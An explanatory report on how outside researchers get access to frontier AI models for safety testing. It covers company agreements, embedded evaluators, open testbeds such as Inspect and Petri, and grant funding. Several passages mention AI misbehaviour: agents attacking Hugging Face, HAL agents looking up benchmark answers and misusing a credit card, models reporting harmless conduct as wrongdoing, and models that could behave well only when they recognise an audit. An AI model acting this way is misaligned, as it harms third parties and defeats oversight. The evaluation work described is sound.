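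Even token scores can reveal trade secrets. A language model typically computes its raw scores for all possible next tokens by multiplying an internal vector of length d by a fixed matrix. Its lists of scores therefore lie in a space of at most d dimensions, and someone who collects more than d of them can work out d, which is a clue to the model's size. Deeper access carries greater risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, and that evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another.

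Casper and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements. An AI company could host auditors in a secure room, or let them run experiments remotely while keeping the weights on its own servers. The company's employees may even pose a greater risk than the auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

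That is a good answer for a few vetted auditors but less convincing for hundreds of university groups, because each additional person adds some risk and takes up staff time. Remote access would scale better, but Casper and colleagues say nobody has yet worked out how to make it flexible, comprehensive and secure at once.

### Testing without an invitation

Researchers without an agreement can still test public models, at some risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. A company could close the researcher's account or take legal action. Some researchers had already lost accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Losing an account can end other projects that depend on the same model, so people may choose harmless topics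 or share their findings only with friends.

Longpre and colleagues propose two protections:

- Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws.
- Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend the researchers' accounts. It could let universities or nonprofits vouch for them, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

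The researchers consider companies' own research programmes a poor substitute because they are underfunded and tend to favour people with connections. They report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get in. Much of this evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so it makes the problem credible but doesn't show how common it is.

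Of the remedies here, a safe harbour would reach the most outside researchers, because it costs a company little and covers people the company doesn't know. But it protects only the testing of models they can already use. It doesn't remove safeguards or give access to activations, and a company's promise doesn't bind a public prosecutor. The agreements that companies have made with chosen evaluators in 2026 don't protect uninvited testers either, because those testers aren't parties to them.

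### Who has special access in 2026

Government institutes were among the first outsiders to test models before release. Leading companies promised the UK institute, AISI, access in 2023. According to *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024), Anthropic and Google DeepMind had provided it by June 2024, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had done so for unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a similar agreement with the US institute in August 2024.

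Even AISI can't always finish its tests. When it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix in its own testing campaigns. But as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out, AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

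METR has gained access to internal information as well as models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* considers evidence from a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February risk report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that they use internally.

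Most outside researchers get much less access. OpenAI's safety fellows receive credits for its models but can't access internal systems. Ordinary customers also can't use some of the models' capabilities. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would restrict the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Security researchers outside that group can't measure the risk that led to the restriction.

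### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model reveals little about how its developer uses it internally, such as which systems its agents can reach and who monitors them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends that companies host independent evaluators to examine this continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would test internal systems, read records and talk to staff, who often know things that, according to the paper, are unlikely to appear in formal documents.

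In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack for OpenAI, but they got only six days on site. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised "employee-like access" too.

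Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

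Other evaluators get less from Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting company, and will pay for that work itself. The two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

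On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four assessors. The terms differ widely:

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects which staff they can interview |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
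| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The details of the limits come partly from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary that quotes the agreements at length.

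Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

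OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no common standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The assessors do get material that outsiders almost never see, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data and model checkpoints (versions saved during training). This access is deep but covers only selected parts of the company, and the agreements leave assessors little room to notice problems that nobody asked about, as an employee could.

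OpenAI's staff may also be reluctant to talk. In October, the company fired three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputes this account, and the public evidence is not enough to determine who is right.

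Early results suggest that inside access can be worth the effort. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders could not have found these through the public interface because the system isn't part of any product.

### A small group with special access

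The agreements have done little to widen participation. By late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had named six embedded or external evaluators between them, none of which is a university: METR, SecureBio, Accenture, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI have six members each, while 2,203 people applied to MATS for one summer.

It makes sense to keep the number of evaluators low because the work requires rare skills and a leak could help criminals or competitors. When evaluators publish their findings, other researchers learn which failures to look for. Evaluators can also move up Anthropic's access tiers. SecureBio began with a pilot review of one report and may get broader access after the current one.

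The companies choose the evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement. An evaluator whose work depends on continued access has a reason to avoid conflict, even if nobody asks it to. Other researchers can't easily correct for this because they can't repeat the experiments. METR's right to challenge redactions in public is a partial safeguard, but it doesn't help a group that never gets access.

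Casper and colleagues describe a proposal that could give many more groups access to a company's model. The company would give researchers an imitation of its model and data, so they could develop their experiments freely, and would then run the finished experiments on the real system without giving them the real weights. The company would still have to pay for the computing, or charge for it, and check that the results revealed no secrets. It could also refuse experiments it disliked, unless someone else had the final say.

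## How open testbeds change the cost of taking part

Outside researchers can use an open testbed without a company's permission, and they pay only for what it doesn't supply. How much this helps a small group depends on how much of a study's cost comes from preparing the test rather than running it.

### Fixed and running costs

Call the cost of preparing a test F. It covers writing the software, building the tasks and checking that the scoring works, and it is the same whether the group then runs the test once or a thousand times. Each run adds a further cost m, mostly model fees and chip time. A study with n runs costs

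> F + m × n

so a group with a budget of B can afford (B − F)/m runs if it builds everything itself. With a free testbed, it can afford about B/m.

In this invented example, F is $50,000 and m is $500:

| Budget | Runs without the testbed | Runs with it |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (small group) | 0 | 20 |
| $60,000 (medium group) | 20 | 120 |
| $5 million (laboratory) | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The small group goes from no tests to 20, the medium group can run six times as many as before, and the laboratory can run 1% more. The laboratory's lead over the medium group falls from 495:1 to 83:1, the ratio of their budgets. It still runs 500 times as many tests as the small group because it has 500 times as much money. A free testbed can narrow the gap in experiments only to the gap in budgets.

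Cutting m doesn't change these ratios. At $250 a run, the small group could afford 40 runs and the laboratory 20,000. But the cut could still make a particular study possible for the small group. If a study needs 30 runs to give a clear answer, the group could afford it at $250 a run but not at $500.

The invented value of F is realistic for agent tests. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before they built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) software, and now takes hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers, setting up nine benchmarks at a person-week each would cost about $54,000 in labour.

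### What each testbed supplies

Testbeds differ in which costs they remove:

| Testbed | What it supplies | What users no longer pay for | What they still pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Software for building and running tests | Programming the test system | Model fees and any new tasks |
| Petri | AI agents that carry out audits | Building scenarios by hand and reading every transcript | Fees for three models |
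| Pythia | Small open models, saved throughout training | Training the models | Running the saved versions |
| Gemma Scope | Trained sparse autoencoders | Training them and storing the activations | GPU time for experiments |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Remote access to the internals of large open models | Renting enough chips to hold the model | Designing and programming the experiment |
| Every Eval Ever | Test results in a common format | Repeating other groups' tests | Tests that nobody has published yet |

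The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. A test in Inspect combines a dataset of tasks, a solver that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer that grades it. In an example from the *Inspect* documentation, the dataset contains a question about how to store passwords securely, the solver passes the question to the model, and a second model compares the reply with a reference answer. To test an agent, the researcher swaps in a solver that can run commands inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The researcher also limits how many tokens the agent may use or how much money it may spend.

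Inspect works with more than 20 model providers, so a group doesn't have to adapt its test to each one. This also saves upkeep, since provider changes can break a group's code. Several of Kapoor and colleagues' scaffolds, for example, broke when OpenAI removed one setting from two of its models. With the companion library Inspect Evals, groups have over 200 ready-made tests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), most tests in the library need only half a gigabyte of free memory, though some need 32 gigabytes. The institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* announced that it was also publishing its working methods, which beginners would otherwise have to learn from colleagues.

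Pythia, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, consists of 16 models in eight sizes, with 154 checkpoints per model, or 2,464 in all. A researcher who wants to know when in training a model picks up a behaviour can test the checkpoints in order instead of training a model. Running them still costs money, since a 200-question test of every checkpoint requires nearly 493,000 answers. The Hugging Face article on evaluation costs cites a warning from Perlitz and colleagues that evaluating checkpoints may cost more than the original training.

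Gemma Scope spares its users a computing bill of up to about $600,000.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US project led by Northeastern University, hosts large open-weight models on shared chips and lets researchers read and change the models' activations over the internet. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes, so a group working alone would need at least eleven 80-gigabyte chips just to load it. At $1.50 per chip-hour, those chips would cost about $12,000 a month, even if nobody used them. Sharing the chips spreads this cost, but users then depend on which models the host offers and how long its funding lasts.

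### From installation to result with Petri

Petri replaces skilled work as well as programming, which makes it a good example to follow from start to finish. An audit with the current version from Meridian Labs goes like this:

1. The researcher installs the software with one command, `pip install inspect-petri`, and enters the keys to their accounts with model providers.
2. They choose from over 170 built-in scenarios, called seeds, or write their own. A seed is a short description in ordinary language. One of the built-in seeds tests whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode.
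3. They choose which models will serve as auditor, target and judge.
4. For each seed, the auditor invents a user, writes the target's instructions and talks to it for up to 30 turns. It also makes up any tools the target can use and the results they return. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
5. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy, and cites messages to justify each score.
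6. The researcher opens the results in a viewer, sorts them by score and reads the most worrying transcripts.

Anthropic used an early version to find out when AI agents report wrongdoing by the organisation they work for. The auditor gave the target a routine job, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and hid evidence of misconduct in the documents. After reading some transcripts, the researchers guessed what had triggered the reports and varied those factors.

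Models reported wrongdoing more often when they acted on their own and when the organisation's leaders were complicit. Some tried to report a company that was only pouring clean water into the ocean, even though the documents described this as safe. This suggests that the models were partly acting out a familiar kind of story.

Because the auditor makes up the tools, the target never touches a real network. A small group can run the test without the security specialists needed to isolate an agent that has real tools. But the target may notice that the scenario is fake. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, the messages carried dates from 2024, which a model trained on later data could recognise as false. Auditors also wrote unlike people, using the word "curious" 233 times as often as users in a collection of real chats. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added new measures to make the scenarios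 more realistic.

Open testbeds can save researchers a lot of time. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building a test of how far a model's answers depend on its written reasoning, and later rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. The comparison probably overstates the saving, because by then they already knew what the test should look like. They also warn that models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios, so researchers still have to supply a good idea and enough detail.

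Petri's users still have to pay for every run. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the auditor usually consumes the most tokens because it rereads the conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the auditor reads 465,000 tokens over 30 turns, or about 79 million for 170 seeds. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, this reading costs about $240, excluding the auditor's output and the other two models. Stopping at 20 turns would cut the reading by more than half. Providers may also block accounts that send too many harmful requests.

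Money also affects how far a group can trust the results. For its launch study, Anthropic used five models as both auditors and judges, which gave 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each of the 14 targets. Comparing the models revealed several problems, including that GPT-5 judged three OpenAI models, itself among them, more leniently than other judges did, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro, as an auditor, often confused its own role with the target's.

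A group that can pay for only one auditor and one judge would find such problems harder to see. Meridian Labs advises users to look at differences between models instead of absolute scores, and to drop audits in which the auditor failed. Comparing models works if the judge is equally harsh on all of them, but not if it gives higher scores to models from its own family.

### Making each run cheaper

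Some testbeds lower m as well as F. PaperBench Code-Dev, a version of PaperBench that doesn't run the agent's code, halves the agent's costs and cuts grading to $10 per paper. A group with $10,000 could evaluate two agents instead of one.

Reusing a stored result avoids almost all the computation needed for a new run. One example from machine learning is NAS-Bench-101, a table of results for different neural network designs. Producing those results took over 100 years of chip time. Researchers can now look up a comparison that would otherwise take between one and more than 100 GPU-hours.

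Stored results could also make language models much cheaper to test. According to the Hugging Face article, a laboratory, a university group, an audit organisation and a journalist may all pay to run much the same test, because most published results give only a final score. The EvalEval Coalition responded with Every Eval Ever, which provides a shared format and tools that convert records from Inspect and other software. Dozens of contributors have added results.

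Using an expensive result twice halves its cost per use, but Ndzomga's shorter agent tests save at least as much. The article therefore overstates the benefit of reuse when it claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening tests combined. Reuse has a clearer advantage for tests in which agents train models, because those tests are harder to shorten.

Detailed records also make new runs more informative. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, recommend comparing two models question by question instead of comparing their averages. If d is the difference between the models' scores on a question, then the average difference over N questions has a standard error of

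> SD(d) / √N

where SD(d) is the standard deviation of the differences. This is usually smaller than the error from comparing averages, because questions that are hard for both models no longer add noise.

Suppose comparing two models' average scores takes 400 questions per model, or 800 runs in total. If the two models' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question is just as precise with 200 questions. If someone has already published the first model's result on each question, the researcher only has to run the second model, which takes 200 runs instead of 800.

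A group can reuse another group's stored results only if both use the same questions and settings. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name, so a stored result may no longer describe the model on sale. The first group to test a new model also has no earlier results to reuse.

Researchers can also use old records to answer new questions. Kapoor and colleagues published all of HAL's logs, and inspecting some of them with a model revealed agents looking up a benchmark's answers online and booking flights with the wrong credit card. Having a model read all 2.5 billion tokens once would cost about $250 with the cheapest model in HAL and $37,500 with the most expensive, nearly as much as HAL itself cost.

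Researchers can also avoid runs that add little. Inspect can store a model's replies, so that an identical request costs nothing the next time. To choose the number of repeats K, Abbas and colleagues first ask 100 questions ten times each. They then look for a K that satisfies

> (average variance within a question) / K ≪ variance between questions

Beyond that point, further repeats hardly improve the average score. A group looking for rare failures may still need them.

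### Who uses the testbeds

Figures on how much the testbeds are used are patchy, and nobody seems to have counted the papers built on each one. The UK AI Security Institute reported in late 2024 that Inspect had over 50 contributors, including other government institutes, frontier laboratories and large safety organisations. Inspect's list of extensions also includes work by Transluce and at least one individual. Around September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, counted 1,281 stars and 286 forks for Inspect on GitHub. Neither number is a good measure of research use, because a star works mostly as a bookmark and a fork is a copy that its owner may never use.

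The best-documented users of Inspect Evals are large organisations. Arcadia Impact, the London nonprofit that ran the library in 2025, named AISI, METR, the research organisation RAND and the US government institute CAISI as users. When it asked users for feedback that September, it received detailed replies from six people at AISI and two at CAISI. Small groups may also use the library without telling anyone, but there is no good evidence of how many do.

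The people who build the library are more varied. Arcadia Impact organised five-week programmes in which five to ten volunteers converted published tests to Inspect, and a manager and a fellow volunteer checked each person's work. One contributor came from a student safety group at Harvard, and another was a software engineer at a data company. An engineer in Melbourne who joined as a volunteer in July 2024 was the project's main senior engineer by January 2025. He got into safety work without moving to London or San Francisco, though his case doesn't show how common this is.

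Researchers from eight universities, Microsoft and Amazon wrote the HAL paper with one independent researcher, Ndzomga. Ndzomga also reproduced HAL at a similar cost, but because he is a co-author, his result is weaker confirmation than one from someone with no connection to the project.

Petri began as a project in two fellowship programmes, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and their fellows were among its first users. According to Anthropic, AISI has since made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Some of these users were outside researchers, but most already belonged to a selective programme or a well-funded institute.

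### Who keeps them working

A testbed's builders have to keep paying for maintenance after they pay F, because tests break. Some evaluations stopped working when Hugging Face updated a software library they used. A popular mathematics benchmark lost its data after a copyright complaint, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* catalogue.

In its 2025 appeal for money, Arcadia Impact said AISI was paying £53,000 for upkeep from September to November. This covered the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, though Arcadia Impact had asked for three. It estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to handle most bug reports and contributions on schedule, but expected to have fewer than 45.

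The project asked for $50,000 to fill the gap, and individual grant-makers on the funding site Manifund provided it. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that a large funder should give it hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

Including that money, the budget was £90,000 for three months. At that rate, a year would cost £360,000, or about £4,000 for each of the roughly 90 evaluations then in the library. That is a good price if many groups would otherwise have to maintain their own copies, but hardly any small group could pay the total.

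Lack of money also limits how well maintainers can check the tests. Volunteers compare a converted test with published results and investigate if the scores differ by more than 5%. To save money, they often use only a random sample, spending at most $100 or covering 10% to 20% of the data. With 100 questions and a true score of 70%, even a perfect conversion would score more than 5 percentage points too high or too low about a quarter of the time. Volunteers therefore waste time on false alarms, and small errors can go unnoticed.

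By May 2026, Inspect Evals had grown to more than 120 evaluations, and its maintainers decided they could no longer keep them all in one package. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes the new system, in which authors keep a new test in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it. By November, another London nonprofit, Generality Labs, was maintaining the library and accepted changes to the library's own code only from approved contributors.

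Listing a test is now easier because its author no longer has to pass a long quality check first. But users have to judge the quality themselves, and newcomers lose the detailed code reviews that earlier volunteers praised.

HAL's team planned to keep adding models and benchmarks for two years. It had completed 26,597 rollouts by April 2026, but then paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. Agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call on two benchmarks. Faults in the test environment affected about 40% of runs on two benchmarks. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in the original version of an airline benchmark.

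HAL's pause was reasonable because more scores of this quality would have been of little use. But groups that had relied on HAL for results on new models had to wait or pay for their own evaluations.

### Ageing tests and leaked answers

Open tests and models go out of date. Once nearly every model passes a test, researchers can't use it to compare them, and they can't use Pythia's small models from 2023 to study a failure that requires the abilities of a frontier model. The software stays useful longer than the questions, because a group that uses Inspect can replace the dataset and keep the rest. Petri has grown from 111 seeds to more than 170, and its auditor writes a new conversation each time. Old tests are still useful for checking whether a failure that developers thought they had fixed has come back.

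Published tests can also end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. Keeping the questions private prevents this, but outside groups then need the owner's permission to use them. Abbas and colleagues note that there is no standard way to run a private test without risking a leak. Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, regularly publish new questions instead, which works as long as someone pays to have them written.

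Leaks can do more harm in tests of behaviour than in tests of knowledge. A model that has learned what a public audit looks like might behave well only when it recognises one. A Petri seed can be as short as a paragraph, so even a small group can write its own and keep them private until it publishes. The best compromise for such a group is probably to use open software and keep some scenarios unpublished, although other researchers can't repeat the test until they see those scenarios.

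### Who gains most and who sets the questions

Frontier laboratories also use the free tools. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In the invented example, the laboratory gained 100 runs from the testbed, five times the total the small group could run.

A company can also learn more from each run than outsiders can. Anthropic gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code from deployed products to make its audits more realistic. A newer add-on, Dish, can test a model with the instructions and scaffold it uses in deployment. A company has all of this for its own models, while outsiders have only what the company publishes.

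These advantages are good evidence that free tools won't close the gap, but they don't justify withholding the tools. Without a free tool, a group with $10,000 would have run no experiments, while a laboratory with $5 million could have built its own. When a company uses a public test, outsiders can also repeat it on the released model to check the company's result.

Another worry is that a company may design tests that suit its own models. Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs partly so that people would see the results as neutral (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). But the change of ownership doesn't remove earlier choices. Anthropic's version had 36 standard scoring dimensions and the current one has 38, so most of them probably still come from Anthropic.

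Tool builders influence what other people study even if they don't intend to. A built-in test takes a researcher only m per run, while a new question also takes time to design and check. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) praises AISI for setting the agenda on risks such as AI systems that improve themselves. This helps if the institute has chosen the right risks. Abbas and colleagues warn of "evaluation monocultures", in which everyone relies on the same tests and so misses the same problems. An error in a shared test can also spread to every study that uses it.

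Inspect Evals favours established institutions when selecting tests. Its *Technical Contribution Guide* gives priority to tests from major AI companies, credible academic groups and well-known safety organisations. It generally rules out tests designed by an individual that nobody else has published or adopted, unless strong evidence shows that they are credible and useful. One edition of the catalogue has 21 entries under knowledge and 14 under coding, but only 6 under scheming, the category for behaviour such as evading oversight. Safety tests also appear under other headings, so this isn't a full count, but someone browsing the library will find many more tests of ability than of deception.

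The maintainers have these rules because they can't check every test, and an unknown author's work is harder to trust. The register may be more open in practice because it sets only four technical requirements, such as using Inspect. However, the guide still lists the old preferences.

Petri is easier to adapt to an unusual question. Anthropic describes its seeds and scoring dimensions as examples, and a researcher can replace both with plain text files. But Anthropic recommends checking a new dimension against transcripts that people have read. That takes skilled people's time, so the smallest groups have the most reason to keep the questions that came with the tool.

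## How shared funding and computing credits are given out

Users of a free testbed still pay for each run and for the staff who design the test and read the results. Shared funding can cover these costs, but how much it helps depends on its form. AISI runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund that makes research grants with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gives researchers credits for its computing service. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the US government offer time on shared clusters of chips. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has committed up to $160 million to one new nonprofit, Resolution.

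| Form of support | Example | What it covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled grants | Alignment Project, £50,000 to £1 million each | Wages, travel, software and computing for one project | Staff training, equipment meant to outlast the project |
| Credits | Thinking Machines Lab, up to $50,000 | One supplier's service | Wages, other suppliers' models |
| Shared clusters | Center for AI Safety, US pilot | Chip time and upkeep of the machines | Wages, fees for closed models |
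| One large grant | Resolution, up to $160 million | Wages and computing for a whole organisation | Nearly every other group |

### Credits from a single supplier

In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab began offering credits for Tinker, a service that lets researchers fine-tune open-weight models without running the chips themselves. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests questions that a small group could study. One is whether safety training can survive later fine-tuning meant to remove it. Another is whether training a model in defensive security skills, such as finding and fixing flaws, also makes it better at attacks. Researchers would test this by fine-tuning a model on the defensive skills and measuring how much defenders and attackers each gained.

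The computing for *SAFER*, the study of small reward models, cost roughly $650, so the largest grant, $50,000, could pay for about 75 such studies. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also cost less than $50,000, but Tinker credits could not have paid for it because it tested closed models.

Credits can't pay wages either. Suppose a study needs $45,000 for wages and $15,000 for computing. A group with a $50,000 cash grant would need another $10,000, while a group with $50,000 in credits would need another $45,000, because the study as planned can use only $15,000 of the credits. The second group could spend the remaining $35,000 in credits on extra experiments, but these may be worth much less to it than their price.

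Companies have good reasons to prefer credits. A credit usually costs the supplier less than its face value, because the price includes a profit margin and some of the chips might otherwise stand idle. Researchers who have written their software for one service may also keep paying for that service after the credits run out.

The topics also suit Thinking Machines Lab's business, since it releases its own open-weight models. That is a reason to look at which questions it funds, but the list includes some whose answers could be unwelcome. The company asks for estimates of the greatest harm an open-weight model could do after release, and it says it would find negative or impossibility results on lasting safeguards useful.

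Some funders combine credits with cash, which avoids most of the problem with wages. The Alignment Project started with up to £5 million in credits from Amazon Web Services (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). At $1.50 per chip-hour, the full amount would pay for about 500 chips for a year, more than the 384 H100s that Harvard had bought. AISI also arranged computing from other providers, and applicants could ask for dedicated hardware if their work needed extra security.

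### Shared clusters

The operator of a shared cluster can employ engineers to keep the chips running, so each research group doesn't need its own engineers. Credits often leave that work to the user. The Center for AI Safety lets approved safety researchers use its cluster for free, but they still have to write their own experiments and can't run closed models on it.

In 2024, the US government started a two-year pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and educators access to computing, data and software, with an emphasis on safe and trustworthy AI. The pilot's planned capacity was about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ per second in a number format common in AI, so that equals roughly 3,800 H100s. This is ten times what Harvard had bought but about 1% of the 350,000 that Meta said it would buy. The comparison is rough, since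 computing centres don't all count calculations in the same format.

A proposal for the full NAIRR budgeted $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing and other resources. That is $375 million a year, less than three days' worth of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Even the full version would leave universities far behind in training frontier models. But at $1.50 per chip-hour, $375 million would buy 250 million chip-hours a year, enough for more than half a million experiments the size of *SAFER*, so a public cluster could help many more researchers enter the field.

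Who gets to use a cluster matters as much as its size. In 2023, Canada's national research computing platform, which serves all the sciences, could meet only about 20% of recent demand for GPUs. With a shortage that large, whoever allocates the GPUs has to choose between one large project and many small ones. CSET warned that the heaviest users may then gain the most.

### How the Alignment Project chose its grants

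AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The original funders included British and Canadian public bodies, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies AWS and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*).

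At its launch, the fund was already large for this kind of research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its main funder. The British research agency ARIA had a much larger programme, worth £59 million, for a single approach called Safeguarded AI.

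UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the process:

1. Between 30 July and 10 September 2025, applicants submitted an expression of interest. They had up to 500 words for the problem, 500 for the results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five earlier pieces of relevant work.
2. Reviewers judged whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to lead to something useful, and whether the team could deliver it.
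3. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to write a full application with the help of a "research sponsor", an expert whom AISI assigned to them.
4. A panel that did not include the sponsors assessed the full applications. Each funder could also score them by its own criteria.
5. A selection board made the final decisions, which AISI planned to send out in November.
6. Successful applicants signed a funding agreement and began work, ideally within two weeks.

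AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5%. These odds are close to those of its earlier Systemic Safety Grants, which paid for research on protecting society and infrastructure from AI risks:

| | Alignment Project | Systemic Safety Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | over 800 | over 300 |
| Shortlisted | 101 (13%) | 82 (27%) |
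| Funded | 60 (7.5%) | 20 (under 7%) |
| Size of grant | £50,000 to £1 million | up to £200,000 |

A short first stage saves applicants a lot of work. Suppose an expression of interest takes 20 hours and a full application another 80. The 800 applicants would have spent about 24,000 hours, or 400 hours for each project funded. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers, this time would be worth about £2.7 million, a tenth of the fund. If all 800 had written full applications, their time would have been worth about £9 million, a third of the fund.

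On the same assumptions, the average applicant spent 30 hours, worth about £3,400, on an application with a 7.5% chance of success. If the £27 million was all grant money, the average grant was £450,000, and a 7.5% chance of winning one was worth about £34,000. The effort of applying was probably not the main obstacle for a group with an average chance. But the rules probably left some people with almost no chance, and for them applying would have been a poor use of time.

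### Researchers without an institution or savings

The grants go to organisations rather than individuals. To lead a project, a researcher needs an employment contract with the host organisation for as long as the funding lasts. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that this usually excludes doctoral students, though they can take part in a project and draw a salary from it. A researcher who moves to another university loses the funding agreement because it is with the old university.

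Independent researchers could apply for AISI grants on their own, and AISI said it would usually pair them with an organisation that could receive and manage the money. But it would decide this case by case, so applicants could not be sure of a host. AISI told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of previous successful work in the field. The grants also don't pay for training, because AISI expects teams to have the skills they need before they start.

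The rules therefore suit an experienced university researcher from another field much better than a talented beginner. An economics professor who has never worked on AI can show years of completed research, which a software engineer who has just finished ARENA usually lacks.

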